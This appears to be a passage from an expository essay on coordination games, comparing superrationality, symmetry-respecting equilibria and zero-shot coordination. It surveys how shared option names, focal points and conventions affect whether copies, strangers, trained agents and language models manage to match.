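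The proposal also gives a poor result in the prisoner's dilemma, the game that superrationality was invented for. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, but so are the two outcomes where only one player defects, since any change would leave the lone defector worse off. Taken literally, the definition makes all three outcomes equally likely. With Hofstadter's payoffs, each player then expects (3 + 0 + 5) / 3, or about 2.67, which is less than the 3 each would get if both were certain to cooperate.

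### Payoffs alone or payoffs with a pairing

This table compares the theories, with each player's payoff in the penny games in brackets:

| | Matching game | Opposite-choice game | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Does renaming one player's options matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***Superrational types*, pure strategies** | Two heads or two tails (1) | Two heads or two tails (0) | Both cooperate | Both yield | Yes |
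| ***Superrational types*, mixed strategies** | Two heads or two tails (1) | Fair coins (1/2) | Both cooperate | Both yield | Yes |
| **Fourny, without added noise** | Rules out nothing | Rules out nothing | Both cooperate | No solution | No |
| **Kosoy, pure strategies** | Any outcome (0 or 1) | Any outcome (0 or 1) | Both cooperate | Both yield | No |
| **Similar players** | Two heads or two tails, equally likely (1) | One of each, equally likely (1) | Any outcome except mutual defection, equally likely | Any outcome except a crash, equally likely | No |

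The last three theories use only the payoffs, so they ignore names. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten required this of theories that choose between equilibria. But no such theory can recommend heads in the matching game. If we swap heads and tails for both players, the payoff table stays the same, so any reason to recommend heads would be an equally good reason to recommend tails.

Such a theory can still favour the winning outcomes over the losing ones, as the theory of similar players does. But a player must choose heads for one winning outcome and tails for the other, so knowing that both are good doesn't tell the player what to do. Favouring the winning outcomes also doesn't explain why copies can win the matching game but not the opposite-choice game, since each game has two winning outcomes.

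Kosoy's theory can provide an explanation if we add a pairing of the players' options to the payoffs and merge the players only according to that pairing. If we pair options by name, the merged player gets 1 in the matching game. In the opposite-choice game it gets 0, or one half if it can toss separate coins for the two players. Exact copies get these same payoffs. In the matching game, the merged player, like the copies, still needs a tie-break between both playing heads and both playing tails.

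If we pair heads with tails instead, the results for the two games are swapped. So the payoff table no longer determines the solution, and anyone using the theory has to find out which pairing describes the players. As before, renaming Column's options doesn't change the result if we also rename them in the pairing.

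## Levers and coins when players share no names

A theory that uses only payoffs can't recommend heads in the matching game, and there is a good case that no theory should. The names of the options don't affect anyone's payoff, so repainting the marks on Column's buttons shouldn't change the advice to Row. Two people who analyse a game separately may also describe it in different words. On this view, the superrational player is wrong to let a renaming change what they expect to win.

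Harsanyi and Selten made this idea a formal requirement in their 1988 book on choosing between equilibria. If renaming the players and options turns one game into another, the same renaming must turn the first game's solution into the second's.

In the penny games, only fair coins meet the requirement. Swapping heads and tails for both players changes neither game, so it must not change the solution either, which means each coin must land heads half the time. If the coins land independently, each game is worth one half.

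Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries, including those that rearrange the options. His proof defines an adjustment that shifts each player's probabilities towards options with a higher payoff than their current strategy. The equilibria are exactly the combinations of strategies that this adjustment leaves unchanged. Because the adjustment depends only on the payoffs, it turns any combination that respects the symmetries into another that does. These combinations form a convex set, meaning the average of any two is also in the set. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the adjustment must leave at least one of them unchanged, and that one is an equilibrium.

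The symmetric equilibrium can be bad. In one of Nash's examples, two players each get 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. If they toss fair coins, each loses 4.5 on average. But ignoring symmetries can be worse. Tewolde and colleagues point out that two drivers in chicken might each look for the equilibrium that suits them best. Both then go straight and lose 10, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium each loses only 0.1 on average.

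Exact copies don't have to respect every symmetry of the penny games. This table shows the most that players with private coins can expect if their strategies must respect just one:

| Symmetry | Matching game | Opposite-choice game |
|---|---|---|
| **Exchange the players, pairing heads with heads** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Exchange the players, pairing heads with tails** | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Swap heads and tails for both players** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

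Copies who see the same names have to meet only the first requirement. They can pick heads because it comes before tails in the alphabet, even though this breaks the third.

### Players without a common language

The third symmetry does constrain players who cannot tell each other's heads from tails. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) study players who want the same outcome but are unsure how their partners will choose among several equilibria. This uncertainty limits how well they can coordinate.

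*Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010) describes the limit as the lack of a common language. You may privately think of your options as "the left one" and "the right one", but this doesn't help if your partner might see them the other way round. The strategies that remain without shared names are called "attainable". This is a more modest reason for ignoring names than Harsanyi and Selten's, because it still lets players who share names use them to coordinate.

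Players without a common language can build one if they play repeatedly and see each other's choices. In the matching game, each player can toss a coin every round until they match, and then repeat the choice that won. Copies with private coins can do much the same in the opposite-choice game. After the first match, both players can identify a winning pair of choices as "what we did last time". Haller and Crawford call such a precedent a focal point, the usual term for a solution that stands out to everyone involved.

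But a precedent can support more than one rule. In a game from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), two agents choose between two levers twice, and lose a point whenever they choose differently. If they happen to match in the first round, they will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Both rules are optimal, and neither requires shared names for the levers. However, if one agent repeats and the other switches, they will choose different levers.

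Choosing between "repeat" and "switch" is another matching game. The payoffs don't favour repeating, though it may seem more natural. Goyal and Janssen examined Haller and Crawford's account and argued that players need some convention to learn to coordinate, and that rationality alone doesn't provide one.

### Nine levers that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a lever game to show how much can depend on whether players share names. You and a stranger each choose one of ten levers, and you get 1 point if you choose the same one. If all the levers look alike, your chance of matching is 1/10. Suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. It is the worst lever to agree on, but the only one you can both identify from the payoffs. If you each choose one of the other nine at random, you match with probability 1/9 and expect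 about 0.11 points. If you both choose the odd lever, you get 0.9.

Mixing doesn't help. If each player chooses the odd lever with probability *q*, and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, each expects:

0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9

This is highest when *q* is 1.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of training an artificial agent for this game. In self-play, the agent controls both players and learns whatever raises its score. It settles on one of the nine ordinary levers and earns 1. But separately trained agents settle on different levers, so they fail when paired.

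Other-play randomly relabels the ordinary levers for each player during training, so the agent can't learn a rule such as "choose lever 7". It learns to choose the odd lever, which earns 0.9 both in training and with a new partner. Hu and colleagues prove that if your partner's designer uses other-play, your designer can't do better than to use it too.

A player who reasons about an exact copy is in the same position as the self-play agent. If the copy sees the same numbers on the levers, both can choose lever 7 and score a tenth of a point more than they would with the odd lever. The requirement to ignore names suits the other-play agent, whose partner may have numbered the levers differently.

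The same difference appears in the penny games if players can also choose the edge of the coin. Suppose each gets *r* if both choose the edge, and nothing if only one does. Without common names, heads and tails are each worth one half in either game, so both players should choose the edge if *r* is more than one half. Copies who share names and have private coins should do the same in the opposite-choice game. In the matching game, however, they can get 1 by choosing heads, so the edge is better only if *r* is more than 1. When *r* is between one half and 1, players of the matching game need to know whether they share names.

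Tewolde and colleagues use a similar example with colours. Two players each choose a colour and are paid only if they match. Three colours pay 12, and a fourth, red, pays 10. Choosing at random among the three gives an average of 4, so players who share no names for the colours should choose red. If the three colours paid 11.9, 12 and 12.1 instead, the best one would seem easy to identify. But Tewolde and colleagues cite van Damme's argument that even slight uncertainty about the payoffs may be enough reason to choose red.

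*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) studies this kind of uncertainty with three levers whose payoffs vary around 5. Each agent sees its own inexact reading of the payoffs, so two agents who both look for the best lever may choose different ones, in which case both lose 2. A difference of 0.01 can break the tie in a penny game only if both players see it and can count on each other to see it.

### Winning without names

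Players who share nothing but their rationality can still solve some coordination games. In *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017) imagine players who might come from different galaxies. The players win or lose together, and they all know which combinations of choices win.

In one example, three robbers want to steal a cake from a bakery. Casper has the crowbar they need for the front door, Jonathan has the lantern they need for the basement, and Jesper has the ladder they need to reach the cake. They run from a constable before agreeing on a way in, so each must choose alone. Casper should go to the front door, because his crowbar is useless in the basement. Jonathan should go to the basement for a similar reason. Jesper has no reason to prefer either entrance, but either will work, because someone with the right tool will be at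 each.

The penny games have no such solution. Goranko and colleagues draw a game by putting each player's options in a column and joining the options that win together. The drawing of each penny game has two separate lines, each joining one of Row's options to one of Column's. They treat games with the same drawing as equivalent, so they count the matching game and the opposite-choice game as one game. Two drivers who meet on a narrow street face the same game, since each must swerve left or right and they can't work out which by pure reason.

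According to the paper, if the players had names, they could win any of these games by agreeing beforehand to use the winning combination that comes first alphabetically. In the opposite-choice game, that is heads for Row and tails for Column. Exact copies share the names but still can't use this rule, because neither knows whether they are Row or Column.

Goranko and colleagues also found it hard to say which rules belong to pure reason. The rule "choose an option that wins with a prime number of combinations of the others' choices, if you have one" doesn't mention names, so it passes their test for depending only on the structure of the game. But it is an arbitrary convention. Banning names therefore doesn't get rid of conventions, as the choice between repeating and switching also shows.

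Players who want to respect a game's symmetries must first find them. Tewolde and colleagues show that this is in general as hard as finding the symmetries of a graph, a network of points and lines. Respecting the symmetries can also make a game harder to solve. When all players get the same payoff, they can find the best outcome by picking the largest number in the table. If their strategies must respect the symmetries, they may have to search over probabilities instead. The penny games are easy because they have so many symmetries. For any two options, even those of different players, some symmetry turns one into the other, so the only strategy that respects all the symmetries is for each player to flip a fair coin.

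### Conventions that seem natural

Players can also fail because they wrongly believe they share a convention. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. Both get 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or off without a penalty, or remove the wall, which reduces the reward for a correct guess to 5. Each can also opt out for a small reward.

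Alice and Bob get 10 if they both take "on" to mean cat or both take it to mean dog. If Bob has no idea which code Alice is using, guessing from the light earns 0 on average, so strangers should remove the wall. Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, which worked when it played with itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code natural.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical instance of themselves. A superrational player might welcome this news, but the models did worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. It now did so only about 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two instances of a model can use a code only if the model has a consistent one, and most of these models didn't. (Newer models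 don't reliably do better: GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.)

The models also wrote programs to play the game, many of which relied on putting the words in order. These programs all put "cat" before "dog", but differed on whether "on" comes before "off". The order can also change with the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). For the same reason, Bunthut's alphabetical tie-break for the matching game works for copies who read the same words but may fail for players who speak different languages.

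In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another was marked with a big red arrow. Players could coordinate on either lever, but most models didn't consistently prefer one. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics imagine a consultant who considers payoffs before labels. If both players followed this consultant's advice, they would both choose the lever that paid more.

Hayler and colleagues got better results by giving the models a shared instruction to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. The models then consistently removed the wall. But in games where the models could have formed a convention as they played, the same instruction led them to keep taking the safe option.

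### How people match

People often share a sense of which option stands out. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's *The Nature of Salience* (1994) tested this in games where players gain only by matching. According to Blume and Gneezy's summary, people often matched more than chance would predict. Mehta and colleagues distinguish several possible reasons, which we can illustrate with pennies. A player might choose heads because it comes to mind first, or because they expect it to come to their partner's mind first. Or they might look for a rule that would guarantee a match if both players followed it, such as "choose the side people usually name first". The results suggested that people don't just pick the first thing that comes to mind.

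Renaming one player's options in the penny games can matter even when the players are strangers rather than copies, as long as they lean the same way. If each player independently chooses heads with probability *h*, their chance of matching exceeds their chance of differing by (2*h* − 1)². For example, if four people in five choose heads, two strangers match 68 per cent of the time and differ 32 per cent.

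Blume and Gneezy designed an experiment where people couldn't rely on names to coordinate, even with themselves. They used a disc with five equal sectors, two black and three white. A participant chose a sector, and the experimenter marked it with a hidden sticker. The experimenter then turned the disc by a random amount, sometimes flipped it over, and asked either the same person or a partner to choose a sector. If the two choices matched, the participants earned 20 shekels, then worth about $5.

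In one version, a single white sector of the disc lay between the two black ones. It was the only sector players could uniquely identify, so two players who both chose it were sure to match. If both chose a black sector, they matched only half the time. They couldn't single out the black sector clockwise from the white one, because flipping the disc reverses clockwise. In another version, the black sectors were side by side, and the distinct sector was the white one opposite them.

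This table shows how many people picked the distinct sector on their first choice:

| | Playing with themselves | Playing with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Black sectors apart** | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| **Black sectors side by side** | 8 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

Many people missed the distinct sector even when they made both choices themselves. Fewer chose it with a partner, which suggests that some people noticed it but doubted that their partner would. The differences between the two versions of the disc are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, but the differences between playing with oneself and playing with a partner are not. With the black sectors apart, the effect of having a partner becomes clear once we add 80 people who faced essentially the same task in another session, 18 of whom chose the distinct sector.

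These doubts were reasonable, because 56 of the same 80 people chose a black sector. A player matched at random with one of the 80 would win 22.5 per cent of the time with the distinct sector and 35 per cent of the time with a black one. Without shared names, the distinct sector is the best choice only if enough other players can find it. In an earlier paper, *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000), Blume and Gneezy also concluded that people may not use the best strategy even when there is only one.

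A player can sometimes show that they have found the distinct sector. In a later session, some participants could take $6 or play the disc game for $10. Two people who chose black sectors would expect only $5 each, so playing made sense only for someone who hoped to do better. When their partners knew about the $6 option, 24 of the 41 participants who played chose the distinct sector, as did 45 of the 77 partners.

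### When players can rely on names

Exact copies can't use the names of their options to coordinate if they don't know which option has which name. Suppose two copies each have a panel with two unmarked buttons, and the organizer tosses a coin for each panel to decide which button means heads. Whichever buttons the copies press, they choose the same side half the time, so both penny games are worth one half. Compared with having shared names, they lose half a point in the matching game. If their own coins always land alike, they gain half a point in the opposite-choice game, because the organizer's tosses randomize their choices independently, as private coins would.

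Copies can rely on names when both see the same words attached to the same options, and strangers can do so to the extent that they share a language and a sense of what comes first. Players should ignore names if someone has shuffled them independently for each player, or if separate designers chose them without a common source.

You may be unsure which of these cases applies. Suppose your partner has numbered the levers as you have with probability *c*, and that otherwise the numbers on the nine ordinary levers are randomly scrambled. If you each choose your own lever 7, your expected payoff is *c* + (1 − *c*)/9. This exceeds the odd lever's 0.9 only if *c* is above about 0.89, so even a modest doubt about shared names is a reason to choose the odd lever.

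The penny games have no safe option like this. If both players choose what they call heads, the matching game is worth (1 + *c*)/2 and the opposite-choice game is worth (1 − *c*)/2. Tossing independent coins is worth one half in both. So unless you have reason to think that your partner's names are the reverse of yours, choosing by name is at least as good as tossing a coin in the matching game, and no better in the opposite-choice game. A player who thinks the names might be shared therefore has a reason to treat the two games differently.
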